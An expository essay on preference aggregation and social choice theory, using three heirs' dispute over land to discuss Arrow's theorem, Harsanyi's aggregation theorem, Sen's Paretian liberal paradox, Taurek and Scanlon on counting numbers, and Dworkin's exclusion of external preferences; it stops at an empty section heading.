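Unrestricted domain requires the rule to handle any combination of preferences, but sometimes people's preferences have a structure that makes them easier to aggregate. For example, three bears must choose the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby prefers warm, then hot, then cold. Along a line from cold to hot, each bear likes the options less the further they are from its favourite in either direction. Theorists call such a profile single-peaked. Duncan Black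 proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and a single-peaked profile, majority voting never cycles and the winner is the median voter's favourite, which here is Baby's choice of warm porridge.

This does not help the heirs. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that a profile with their pattern of rankings is not single-peaked on any arrangement of the options. Whichever use of the land goes in the middle, one heir ranks it last, but in a single-peaked profile nobody ranks the middle of three options last.

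Some political scientists hope that discussion can produce the missing structure by getting people to see a decision along one shared dimension. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, results from deliberative opinion polls, which record participants' preferences before and after a discussion, are consistent with this. The heirs might come to see their choice as one about how far to disturb the land. But then the cycle would disappear because their preferences had changed, not because of the aggregator's method. If Cora still thought the choice was about what the dead are owed, the cycle would remain.

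### Rankings with gaps

A rule could also leave two options unranked whenever people disagree about them, and Adler's theorem about moral preferences leads to a rule of this kind. But the heirs disagree about every pair of options, so such a rule would leave all their options unranked.

A subtler proposal keeps the ranking complete but lets ties be intransitive, so that x can tie with y and y with z even though x ranks above z. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if Arrow's other conditions stay in place, this allows only what he called oligarchies. In an oligarchy, x ranks above y whenever every member of a certain group strictly prefers x, and y cannot rank above x if even one member does. If the group has one member, she is a dictator. If it includes everybody, all three of the heirs' uses tie. Greaves and Lederman's theorem about extended preferences leads to a similar veto without requiring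 completeness. An aggregator can leave disputed pairs unranked, but then the rule doesn't answer the questions she wanted it for.

### Looking at the third option

Many theorists would rather give up independence, as the Borda count does. Suppose Cora swaps her two lower choices, so that she ranks the shrine first, the wood second and the farm third. The wood's score rises to seven, the shrine's stays at six and the farm's falls to five. The wood now ranks above the shrine, with which it was previously tied, although nobody has changed their mind about which of the two is better.

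This dependence also lets a voter gain by lying. If the heirs settle the original tie with a fair lottery over the three uses, Ana's expected utility is (1 + 0.55 + 0)/3, or about 0.52. If she falsely puts the wood first and the farm second, the wood wins with seven points and she gets 0.55. Borda reportedly replied to such complaints that his method was intended for honest people. But Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that under any non-dictatorial rule that accepts every profile, always picks one winner and can pick any of three or more options, some voter will sometimes gain by misreporting her preferences.

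Manipulation is a good reason to worry about voting rules that violate independence, but it matters less when the aggregator already knows people's preferences and wants to know what they imply. Arrow defended independence on the grounds that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, objects that the condition also excludes preferences about available ones. In the US presidential election of 2000, it was reasonable to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush without considering how voters would have ranked Abraham Lincoln, but independence also requires ignoring how they ranked Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

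The economist Marc Fleurbaey argues that judging fairness can require the information that independence excludes. Suppose Ann has ten apples and two oranges, while Bob has three apples and eleven oranges. Someone proposes moving an apple and an orange from Bob to Ann. Ann favours the transfer and Bob opposes it, whatever their tastes in fruit. Whether it would be fair may depend on whether either of them envies the other's basket. To find out, the aggregator must ask whether they would rather swap, but independence forbids a rule from using their answers when it ranks the allocations with and without the transfer.

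This seems a strong objection to imposing the condition on judgements of welfare or fairness. But dropping the condition only lets the aggregator use more of the heirs' rankings, and those rankings are symmetrical. She still needs another kind of information to break the tie.

### Strength of preference

Arrow's rule receives only rankings, so an obvious addition is how strongly people prefer one option to another. In 1970 Sen extended the framework to let people submit utilities. He found that if the rule cannot compare utilities between people and Arrow's other conditions hold, it must still be a dictatorship.

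When a rule compares the farm with the wood, independence restricts it to Ana's utilities for those two options, 1 and 0.55. Her scale is arbitrary, so rescaling her utilities must not change the result. But rescaling can turn 1 and 0.55 into 1000 and 0, or into any other two numbers with the first one larger, so the rule can use only their order. Rescaling also preserves the ratio between differences in her utilities, but calculating that ratio requires a third option, the shrine, which independence excludes. Zero-one scaling violates independence because it takes account of other options, as the quarry example showed.

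Interpersonal comparisons remove the impossibility. If the aggregator can compare how well off different people are, she can rank options by the position of the worst-off person, roughly as John Rawls proposed for the distribution of social goods. If she can compare gains and losses, she can add them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, when welfare is being aggregated, Arrow's impossibility comes from a lack of comparability. The theorem therefore doesn't count against utilitarians who have a rate for weighing one person's gains against another's losses, but they have to get that rate from outside the theorem.

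Grading seems to be a less demanding alternative. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed having voters grade each option in words, then ranking the options by a refinement of their median grades. Ranking by the median alone meets versions of all of Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover grades. Suppose Ana calls the farm excellent, the wood acceptable and the shrine terrible; Ben calls the wood excellent, the shrine poor and the farm terrible; and Cora calls the shrine excellent, the farm acceptable and the wood terrible. The farm and the wood tie with a median of "acceptable", ahead of the shrine.

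If Ana grades more generously and calls the wood "good", although she feels the same about it as before, its median rises to "good" and it wins. The method therefore relies on everyone using the words in the same way, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a result closely related to Arrow's applies again if people's thresholds for the grades are allowed to differ widely. Relying on a shared grading language is still a kind of interpersonal comparison, though such a language is more plausible than a shared unit of utility, especially among wine tasters or examiners who have trained together.

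### Harsanyi's weighted sum

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem reaches a much more positive conclusion. It concerns a fixed set of people with fixed preferences, so it does not need a condition like independence of irrelevant alternatives that links different profiles. Instead, it imposes strict requirements on how both individuals and society evaluate risk. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the assumptions as follows:

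1. Each individual's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If lottery A is at least as good as lottery B for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

If all three hold, a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities represents the overall ranking, and every weight is positive.

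The argument begins with the third assumption. If two lotteries give each heir the same expected utility, neither is better for anyone, so they must be equally good overall. Social utility therefore depends on a lottery only through three numbers, the heirs' expected utilities. Now toss a fair coin to decide between lotteries p and q. Each heir's expected utility for the toss is halfway between her expected utilities for p and for q. Because society also obeys expected utility theory, its utility for the toss is halfway between its utilities for p and for q. The same holds in proportion for a biased coin. A function of three numbers that always behaves like this has the form

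*W* = *c* + *w*₁·*u*(Ana) + *w*₂·*u*(Ben) + *w*₃·*u*(Cora),

where *c* and the *w*'s are constants. The Pareto condition then allows us to choose positive weights.

No nonlinear formula for combining the heirs' utilities always makes the value of a coin toss equal the average value of its two outcomes. For example, if an aggregator who cared about equality multiplied the utilities instead of adding them, the product for a coin toss would generally differ from the average of the two outcomes' products. Critics have asked why society's preferences should have to meet this requirement. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that if giving an indivisible good to one person is exactly as good as giving it to another, the axioms make a fair coin toss no better than either, although many people think the toss would be fairer.

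Even someone who accepts all the assumptions learns little about how to rank the heirs' options. If Ana's weight is 0.55, Ben's is 0.725 and Cora's is 0.955, the utilities in the original table give the farm, the wood and the shrine the same weighted total, 1.0275. Increasing Ana's weight slightly produces her ranking, with the farm first and the shrine last. A slight increase in Ben's or Cora's weight instead produces that heir's ranking. All these results satisfy Harsanyi's conditions.

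Any ranking of the three uses and of lotteries over them that obeys expected utility theory can be written as a sum of the heirs' utilities with some set of positive weights. The Pareto condition rules out none of these rankings, because no lottery over the uses is better than another for one heir without being worse for someone else. The theorem shows that weights exist to represent a given social ranking, but it does not derive a ranking from the heirs' preferences.

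The weights also depend on the arbitrary scale of each heir's utilities, so it is meaningless to say that Ana and Cora have "equal weights" until their utilities are measured in a common unit. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem*, d’Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which it makes no difference who receives which utility number. Anonymity is a natural requirement of impartiality if a gain of 1 means the same for everyone, but otherwise it turns an arbitrary choice of scale into a moral ranking.

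### Is it a sum of well-being?

Sen and the economist John Weymark also argued that Harsanyi's theorem would not establish utilitarianism even if the weights were settled. Utilitarians say that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. The utilities in the theorem are numbers that represent rankings of lotteries, and nothing in the proof shows that they measure well-being. Sen complained that the theorem contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" that could be added up to give social welfare.

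Ana's utilities could differ from her well-being because of her attitude to risk. Suppose her well-being with the wood would be only 30 per cent of the way from its level with the shrine to its level with the farm, but she gives the wood a utility of 0.55 because she dislikes gambling. Suppose also that Ben's and Cora's utilities match their well-being and that the scales in the table are comparable. The wood then has the largest total utility, at 1.55 against 1.50 for the farm. But its total well-being is only 1.30, against 1.50 for the farm, so a utilitarian who wants to maximise well-being should choose the farm.

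Weymark added that Harsanyi's formula is a weighted sum partly because of the numbers chosen to represent individuals' rankings. If utilities are never negative, for instance, their squares represent the same rankings. Using the squares would leave society's ranking unchanged, but its formula would no longer be a weighted sum of the individuals' numbers.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether "well-being" had a precise enough meaning for him to get it wrong. She imagines people who store cubic packages and can all tell which of two is bigger. They can't say whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they specify whether they mean twice the side, the face area or the volume. Greaves suggests that "well-being", as nineteenth-century utilitarians used it, was similarly imprecise. Its meaning determined which of two lives was better for the person living it,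 but perhaps not whether one improvement was twice as large as another. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to adopt the scale that comes from preferences over lotteries and see whether utilitarianism, made precise in that way, is true.

Greaves compares this with the word "mass" in physics. Relativity distinguishes two quantities that Newton's followers had not separated, and a textbook author who reserves the word for one of them clarifies the old usage rather than misreporting it. Greaves tentatively thinks it more likely than not that "well-being" was indeterminate in this way. She accepts the separate criticism about weights and agrees that Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted version of utilitarianism.

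Her defence is persuasive against the charge that Harsanyi changed the subject, but less so if well-being is a definite amount of something, such as pleasure, which could have its own scale even if nobody ever gambled. Her defence also makes the result less authoritative than Harsanyi hoped. If several scales fit the old meaning of "well-being" equally well, "total well-being is greatest with the wood" may be true on one scale and false on another, and choosing the lottery scale is a decision about how to use the word "well-being".

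In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) try to answer Sen without redefining anything. They imagine a classical utilitarian who already has a measure of well-being and ranks riskless options by its sum. They assume that she can extend this ranking to lotteries while satisfying Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that, if the options are varied enough, her measure of well-being must match the individuals' lottery-based utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Any other observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank options by a weighted sum of well-being, though the weights may be unequal.

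Sen's most natural objection is to the assumption about lotteries. Suppose only Ana's interests are at stake, and she can have either the wood for certain or an even chance of the farm or the shrine. She prefers the wood, which has a utility of 0.55 for her, to the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.5. A utilitarian who maximises expected well-being would choose the gamble for her, because its expected well-being is 0.5 and the wood's is 0.3. This utilitarian therefore violates the Pareto condition for lotteries, so Fleurbaey and Mongin's proof does not apply to that view. Whether the utilitarian is wrong depends on whether morality should defer to Ana's caution.

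### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have known probabilities. Usually people must estimate the probabilities themselves, and their estimates differ. The natural extension would be for society to combine people's beliefs into a single set of beliefs and their utilities into a single utility function, and then to maximise expected utility.

Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that this plan has a serious flaw. Any procedure that aggregates beliefs and utilities separately, adopts any probability on which everyone agrees, and never chooses an option when everyone prefers another must take its beliefs from a single person. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995 without assuming that beliefs and utilities are aggregated separately. If people's beliefs and utilities are both sufficiently diverse, a society with coherent beliefs and utilities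 of its own can satisfy a basic Pareto condition only by sharing one person's preferences, and it cannot satisfy the stronger condition in Harsanyi's theorem.

A duel shows where the difficulty comes from. Two men would each get a utility of 1 from winning, 0 from losing and 0.6 from not fighting. Each thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of winning, so each expects a utility of 0.8 from the duel and prefers to fight. Under the Pareto principle, society should therefore rank the duel above peace. But if the first man's chance of winning is *p*, his expected utility from fighting is *p* and his opponent's is 1 − *p*. Fighting is better than peace for both only if *p* and 1 − *p* are both greater than 0.6, which is impossible, so no single estimate of the odds could justify both men's preference for the duel.

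Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler used a duel of this kind in 2004 to argue that the Pareto principle is too strong when beliefs differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls such agreement spurious unanimity, because the two men agree only for incompatible reasons. The heirs could be in the same position. If each of them is 70 per cent sure that a court would let her or him decide what to do with the land, all three will prefer suing to drawing lots, although their chances of winning can't add up to 210 per cent.

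Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying the Pareto principle only where people agree about the relevant probabilities. Under their assumptions, society's utility function is then a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of individual probabilities. This restriction avoids the impossibility and is easy to motivate, since a person may have the final word on what she wants without having any special authority about who would win a duel. But the aggregator now needs two sets of weights, which the theorem doesn't determine.

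The aggregator must also decide which of people's attitudes are beliefs about facts. A forecast about the court plainly is one. Cora's conviction that the dead are owed a shrine is harder to classify. If the aggregator treats it as part of what Cora wants, she defers to it, but if she treats it as a belief, she may average it with the opinions of people who think the dead are owed nothing.

### What the theorems leave open

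Arrow's theorem restricts rules that someone chooses before knowing what people will prefer. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if everyone's tastes changed we would have "a new world and a new order", and the new ranking would not have to match the old one in any particular way. On this view, the heirs need a ranking only for the preferences they actually have. Arrow's independence condition compares different profiles, so it does not apply to the heirs' single profile, and his theorem doesn't exclude any possible ranking.

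Later theorists proved similar impossibility results for a single profile by replacing independence with a neutrality condition. If people's preferences between x and y follow the same pattern as their preferences between z and w, neutrality requires the rule to treat both pairs in the same way. That excludes most of what people ordinarily consider relevant to justice. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and someone proposes taking a little from Peter to give to Paul. Paul favours the transfer and Peter opposes it. Their preferences would be the same if Paul were rich and Peter poor, so a neutral rule that ranks the transfer above no transfer when Peter is rich must also do so when he is poor.

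So an aggregator who believes that need, desert or a past promise matters has good reason to reject neutrality. If the heirs' father had promised Cora a shrine, the aggregator could rank the shrine first without contradicting any of these theorems. A utilitarian with a well-founded rate of exchange could likewise rank first whichever use had the greatest total. Either ranking might be correct. But the heirs' three rankings, treated symmetrically, produce only a tie, so anyone who defends a winner must also justify relying on the promise or the rate.

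## Does adding up preferences ignore the separateness of persons?

Suppose an aggregator has found a defensible rate of exchange, and the wood has the largest total at that rate. The wood is worse than the farm for Ana and Cora, but Ben gains more than the two of them lose. Neither Ana nor Cora receives any of Ben's gain. Many philosophers think this makes the total the wrong thing to maximise, however accurate the measurement.

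### Trade-offs within a life and between lives

A person who visits the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, which is sensible because she gets the benefit herself. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society and end up "conflating all persons into one". Robert Nozick and Thomas Nagel made related complaints, and philosophers call them all the separateness of persons objection. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, remark that the reasoning behind it is hard to pin down. Critics have used it to make at least three claims:

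- One person's gain does not compensate another person for her loss.
- It is wrong to use one person for the benefit of others.
- Different people's good does not combine into an overall good that anyone could maximise.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. A person may think that five deaths are worse than one and still refuse to kill one person to save five. Norcross (2009), in *Two dogmas of deontology*, similarly distinguishes objections to using sums to measure how good outcomes are from objections to using them to decide what we should do.

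### Losses without compensation

Rawls's point defeats one argument for adding up preferences, which is that society should maximise its total because a prudent person maximises hers. Anyone who argues this way needs a reason to treat society as one person. Chappell and Meissner accept this but point out that many arguments for utilitarianism take a different form. Harsanyi's theorem is partly open to Rawls's complaint, since it requires society's ranking of lotteries to meet a standard of rationality designed for single agents.

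As a general principle, though, "no loss without compensation" is too strong. Anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor accepts that some people should lose so that others can gain. Chappell and Meissner cite David Brink's observation that Rawls's own theory often requires uncompensated sacrifices from the wealthy. Brink (2020), in *Consequentialism, the separateness of persons, and aggregation*, adds that the objection does not apply to consequentialists who count a fair distribution as good in itself. He also argues that the separateness of persons raises the question of how far to aggregate but does not answer it.

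Derek Parfit replied in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, many of which weaken over the years. If he is right, the boundary between two lives is less deep than Rawls supposed, and it may matter less whether a burden and a benefit fall in the same life.

But Parfit's view of identity can also support the opposite conclusion. If Ana at eighty has little connection with Ana at twenty, a benefit at eighty may not fully compensate her for a burden at twenty. That would give us a reason to care how benefits are spread within a life as well as between lives. Parfit recognised both possibilities. His account weakens the contrast between the dentist's patient and the three heirs, but it doesn't settle whether an aggregator should add freely in both cases or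 in neither.

### Using one person for others

Nozick objected that using someone for another's benefit ignores the fact that "his is the only life he has". Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark write in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* that Rawls similarly thought utilitarians violate Kant's maxim that people are ends and not merely means. Chappell and Meissner reply that the people who would benefit also have only one life each. They argue that others may use us with full respect if morality already requires us to accept the burden.

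That answer works only if someone has shown that morality does require it, and Nozick disputes that it does. But his complaint is about how people may bring outcomes about, so aggregators can still rank outcomes by their totals. If Cora owned the land alone, an aggregator could consistently believe that the farm would be best overall and that nobody may take the land from her.

### Should the numbers count?

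Taurek (1977) rejects the idea of an overall good more directly in *Should the Numbers Count?*. He imagines having a drug that could save the life of either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Most people think he should save the five because five deaths are worse than one. Taurek asks for whom five deaths are worse. Each of the five would be worse off if David got the drug, but David would be worse off if they did, and Taurek thinks David makes no moral mistake in preferring to live.

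Taurek argues for this by changing who owns the drug. If David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. If a friend of David's owned it, Taurek thinks the friend could give it to him, because a third party may care about David's life as David does. But if the five deaths were so much worse that any impartial person had a duty to prevent them, liking David could not cancel that duty, just as it could not cancel a contract to deliver the drug to the five. Taurek concludes there is no such duty. He thinks someone with no favourites should toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance, and Taurek would do the same if it were fifty people against one.

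If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue the five in one room rather than toss a coin between them and the one in another, because he would want to keep as much value as possible. With people, he cares about what each loss means to the person who suffers it, and nobody in the group of five suffers a loss five times as great as David's. In the same way, he argues, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

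The weakest part of the argument is the step from what David may do to what his friend may do. Taurek accepts that if Bill may keep his own arm instead of saving Carol's life, a stranger may also save Bill's arm and let Carol die. Many people would excuse Bill but not the stranger, who would lose nothing by saving Carol.

Additional people also pose a problem for Taurek. Suppose he is about to toss his coin between David and one other patient when a third patient arrives, whom he could save along with the second. He would still toss the coin. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) asks why the losses of additional people should count for nothing, even if nobody's loss is greater because others share it. Taurek can answer that the third patient has the same chance of survival as everyone else. Both sides can claim to treat people equally, so appealing to equality is unlikely to settle the dispute.

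Taurek does let numbers matter when people agree on a policy in advance. If six people buy the drug together before any of them knows who will need the full dose, a policy of saving the five gives each a five in six chance of survival, while a coin toss gives each one in two. Each can accept this policy for their own sake, without judging one outcome better overall. Taurek's example is a Coast Guard captain who must choose between a crowd at the north end of a volcanic island and a handful of people in the south. If the islanders already know where they will be, those in the south have no such reason to agree.

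### The injured man and the football match

T. M. Scanlon's best-known case, which *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes in full, involves losses of very different sizes. Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match with an hour left. His injury will not get worse if the station waits.

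Suppose the wait would lower Jones's well-being by 1,000 units and the interruption would lower each viewer's by a thousandth of a unit. With more than a million viewers, total well-being is greater if Jones waits. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, however many people are watching, because we should compare complaints one person at a time and no viewer's complaint is nearly as serious as his. Unlike Taurek, Scanlon lets the number of people break ties between equally serious losses. Bertram, perhaps not entirely seriously, doubted that most people would share Scanlon's conviction about Jones.

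Parfit explained the case while still adding benefits together. He argued that we should help Jones because he is much worse off than the viewers, and benefits to worse-off people matter more. If gains to Jones count a hundred times as much, it takes more than a hundred million viewers to outweigh him. But whatever finite weight his gains are given, some number of viewers would still outweigh him. Chappell and Meissner suspect that people resist this conclusion because they cannot really grasp very large numbers.

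Parfit also attacked the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of 1,051,201 people faces this choice once for each member and always chooses the year, everyone gains one year. They would each have gained 1,051,200 minutes, or two years, if they had always chosen the minutes, so following the principle leaves them all worse off.

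This is a good reason not to adopt the principle as a standing policy, but Scanlon can explain why without adding anything up. In the repeated case, everybody prefers the minutes, so the Pareto principle is enough to justify choosing them. In a single choice, one person loses a year and nobody gains more than a minute. Chappell and Meissner argue that the single choice must have the same answer, because the value of giving everyone a minute does not depend on what happens in the other choices. But this assumes that the choice has an overall value, which their opponents deny.

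An aggregator who refuses to add must still compare people. Nagel suggested looking for the result that is least unacceptable to the person who finds it most unacceptable. Each use of the heirs' land is somebody's last choice, so following this advice would require knowing whose last choice is hardest to bear. Scanlon likewise has to compare Jones's pain with a viewer's disappointment, which is easy, unlike the comparison among the heirs.

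### Caring about each person

Richard Yetter Chappell disagrees with the critics, but he accepts that there is something wrong with a person who cares only about the total. Such a person, with enough anti-venom for only one of two poisoned people, would feel as indifferent between them as between a $20 bill and two tens. In *Value Receptacles*, he proposes a "token-pluralistic" utilitarianism, on which each person's welfare is a distinct good and the right attitude when choosing between people is to feel torn. Chappell and Meissner compare this to an art lover who smothers a fire with one painting to save five others and regrets the loss of that particular painting.

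Seth Lazar, quoted in Chappell's *Acts, Attitudes, and the Separateness of Persons* (2018), objects that the critics were worried about what we ought to do, not about our attitudes. This seems right about Nozick. If a utilitarian takes David's drug by force, her regret hardly helps him.

Chappell, in *Separate people have independent value*, goes further and claims that only people who aggregate value each person independently. Someone who wants either fudge or chocolate may be satisfied with one, which suggests that she has a single desire for something tasty. If she has separate desires for a walk and a dessert, getting both is better than getting one. So a person who separately wants each of five people to live will want all five to survive more than she wants just one to survive. Chappell contrasts her with "Generic Jim", whose only moral desire is that the worst-off position be as good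 as possible. Jim stops caring about someone's suffering once he finds anyone worse off.

The argument is persuasive against Jim, but Taurek, unlike Jim, wants each of the six patients to live. If he could save either David alone or David and somebody else, he could prefer to save both, because that is better for one person and worse for nobody. His separate desires support that choice without being added up. They favour the five over David only if their strengths are added together, and Taurek denies that they should be. Chappell has shown that an aggregator can value people separately, and so need not treat them as interchangeable, but he has not shown that everyone who values people separately must aggregate.

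His argument also works best when the stakes are equal, as with one life against another. A benevolent stranger who separately wanted Ana, Ben and Cora to get what they want would still have to decide how strongly to want this for each of them.

### Preferences about other people's lives

An aggregator who adds up preferences also has to decide which preferences to count. Suppose Ben's preferences partly reflect spite. He puts the farm at 0 only because he would hate to see Ana get her way. Without the spite he would put it at 0.2, with his other utilities unchanged. If the aggregator excludes the spite, the farm's total on the original scales rises from 1.5 to 1.7 and overtakes the wood's 1.55. If the aggregator also leaves out Cora's row, because her ranking rests on a belief about what the dead are owed and not on her own interests, the farm falls to 1.2 and the wood wins again.

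The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a general rule for such cases, which is to count personal preferences and exclude external ones. BLTC Research, which publishes an online guide to utilitarianism, explains that a personal preference is about what I do or get, and an external preference is about what other people do or get. Under this rule, my wish to be rich should count, and so should yours, but my wish that you be poor should not. Dworkin argued that including external preferences is a form of double counting. If people who never swim support a new pool because they admire swimmers, each swimmer benefits from her own preference and an admirer's, so she counts for more than one person.

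Taken literally, the charge of double counting is doubtful, because the admirer's preference is counted only once, as his own. Dworkin's deeper concern was equality. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have less simply because they are Jews. A utilitarian adds up preferences because she thinks everybody matters equally, and Dworkin argued that she cannot consistently give weight to a preference that rests on denying this. A critic could reply that counting the Nazi's wish does not mean endorsing it, since it gets the same weight as anyone else's and may be outvoted. But where Nazis far outnumber Jews, it may not be outvoted.

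Dworkin used the distinction to defend individual rights. Writing on pornography, Dworkin (1981) describes a "goal-based" case for tolerance, which depends on censorship having worse consequences in the long run. If moral disapproval is left out of the sum of preferences, the case for tolerance depends much less on predicting those consequences.

Harsanyi defended a narrower exclusion, which removes only antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He thought that utilitarians help people satisfy their preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. His exclusion keeps the kind preferences that Dworkin's would remove, such as a grandmother's wish that her grandson do well. But it also requires the aggregator to judge people's motives. Ben's preference may come from a belief that Ana has already had more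 than her share, rather than from envy or malice.

Some preferences are hard to classify under either rule. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, lists personal preferences based on external ones as a separate category. Someone who wants to live on a street without Catholics has a preference about her own surroundings, but only because of what she thinks of other people.

An obvious objection to all such filters is that somebody has to make an ethical judgement before the aggregation starts. Dworkin and Harsanyi could reply that aggregation already involves this judgement, because equal respect or goodwill is the reason for adding up preferences at all. That is a good answer to the charge that their filters are arbitrary. It is less help in finding a result that does not depend on the aggregator's own ethics, since Cora may share neither Dworkin's idea of equality nor his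 view that her beliefs about the dead should not count.

Counting every preference would also be an ethical judgement, because it would let a sadist's pleasure count against his victim's pain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that pure preference utilitarianism appeals to people who want to enact everyone's combined will rather than impose their own, but he thinks it fails in cases such as sadism.

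### Lewd, Prude and the book

Carlsmith calls preferences about what other people do in a space that is properly theirs "meddling preferences". He imagines law-abiding neighbours who mainly want to fill their homes with paperclips, and he thinks a liberal should let them, even if she can think of better uses for the money. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that this kind of tolerance can conflict with the Pareto principle.

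In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, and either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. They rank the options as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let it corrupt Lewd. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but he would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it even more. Two principles govern the choice: each man has the last word on whether he himself reads the book, and the Pareto principle holds.

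1. Compare "Lewd reads it" with "nobody reads it". Prude does not read the book in either case, so the choice is Lewd's. He prefers to read it, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. Compare "nobody reads it" with "Prude reads it". Lewd does not read the book in either case, so the choice is Prude's. He prefers not to, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
3. Compare "Prude reads it" with "Lewd reads it". Both men prefer the first, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads it" ranks above "Lewd reads it".

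Each option now has another ranked above it, so there is no best one. Sen showed that every rule faces this problem if it accepts all combinations of individual preferences, satisfies the Pareto principle, and lets at least two people each decide how one pair of options is ranked. His proof does not use Arrow's independence condition. Knowing how strongly Prude and Lewd feel would not help either. A utilitarian who added up comparable utilities would get a consistent ranking, but only by overriding someone's say over his own reading.

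### Ways out of the paradox

Two early critics, Hillinger and Lapham, argued that liberals do not claim a general freedom to affect other people's welfare. Prude minds what Lewd reads, so on this view Lewd has no right that could conflict with the Pareto principle. Sen (1971), in a reply also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, called this version of liberalism an "empty box" because it would protect a person's freedom only when nobody objected.

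Another response, which List counts among the standard ones in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, is to rule out the combinations of preferences that produce the cycle. If people cared mainly about their own reading, the cycle would not arise. That may be a reason to encourage tolerance, but it doesn't help an aggregator who must work with the preferences Prude and Lewd actually have. Others hoped to avoid the paradox by allowing for the different ways people understand the same situation. Mapping Ignorance, a popular science site, reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung that the conflict can still arise.

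Nozick thought that people should exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world. Any social ranking then applies only to what remains, so rights do not enter the ranking itself. Lewd then reads the book and Prude does not. This removes the contradiction, but both men would still have preferred Prude to read it instead, so the outcome violates the Pareto principle.

Dworkin's filter leads to the same outcome for a different reason. Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, but only because of what it might do to Lewd. Lewd also prefers that Prude read it, but only because he wants Prude to squirm. Without these external preferences, step 3 fails, and Lewd gets the book.

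Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should instead be able to waive their rights. If Prude insists on not reading the book, Lewd will read it, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude therefore does better to waive his right and read it himself, which both men prefer. Such an agreement respects their choices, although enforcing it might require someone to check that Prude actually reads the book. An aggregator who follows Gibbard therefore gives the book to Prude, while one who follows Dworkin gives it to Lewd, and the two men's rankings do not determine which aggregator is right.

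## Would fully informed and rational agents come to agree?

People might lose some of the preferences that are hard to aggregate if they knew more and reflected more. Ben's spite might fade if he understood Ana better, and Prude might stop worrying about what a novel would do to Lewd. If correcting everyone's mistakes left them all with the same preferences, an aggregator would have no conflicts to settle and would not need to decide how much weight to give one person's preferences relative to another's.

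### Moral facts as idealised preferences

Firth's is the classic ideal-advisor theory, the kind that identifies moral facts with idealised preferences. The philosopher Peter Railton gives separate accounts of a person's good and of morality. Ana's good is what a fully informed and rational version of her would want the actual Ana to want. An act is morally wrong if people in general, considering everyone's well-being impartially and with full information, would disapprove of allowing it in their basic scheme of cooperation. So Ana's idealised preferences settle what is good for her, but moral questions depend on everybody's idealised preferences.

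Railton treats the idealised Ana as an advisor, not a model to copy. The pseudonymous crazy88, co-author of an article on these theories, points out that someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would already know. That version can still advise her to check.

Adler explains the appeal of such theories by two common assumptions, that people can be wrong about morality and that their moral judgements tend to motivate them. Facts about idealised preferences fit both. I can be mistaken about what I would want if I knew more, and believing that a calmer, better-informed version of me would want me to apologise may well move me to do it. The theories also explain moral facts without positing anything beyond facts about psychology. Adler finds them most plausible as discoveries, like the discovery that water is H₂O, rather than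 as definitions of the word "wrong".

Richard Brandt suggested in 1979 that "wrong" could mean prohibited by any moral code that all fully rational people would tend to support for their society. But he added that if rational people would support different codes, it might be better for each speaker to use "wrong" to mean prohibited by the code she would support herself. Ana and Cora could then call each other's plans wrong without contradicting each other.

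### Smith's argument for convergence

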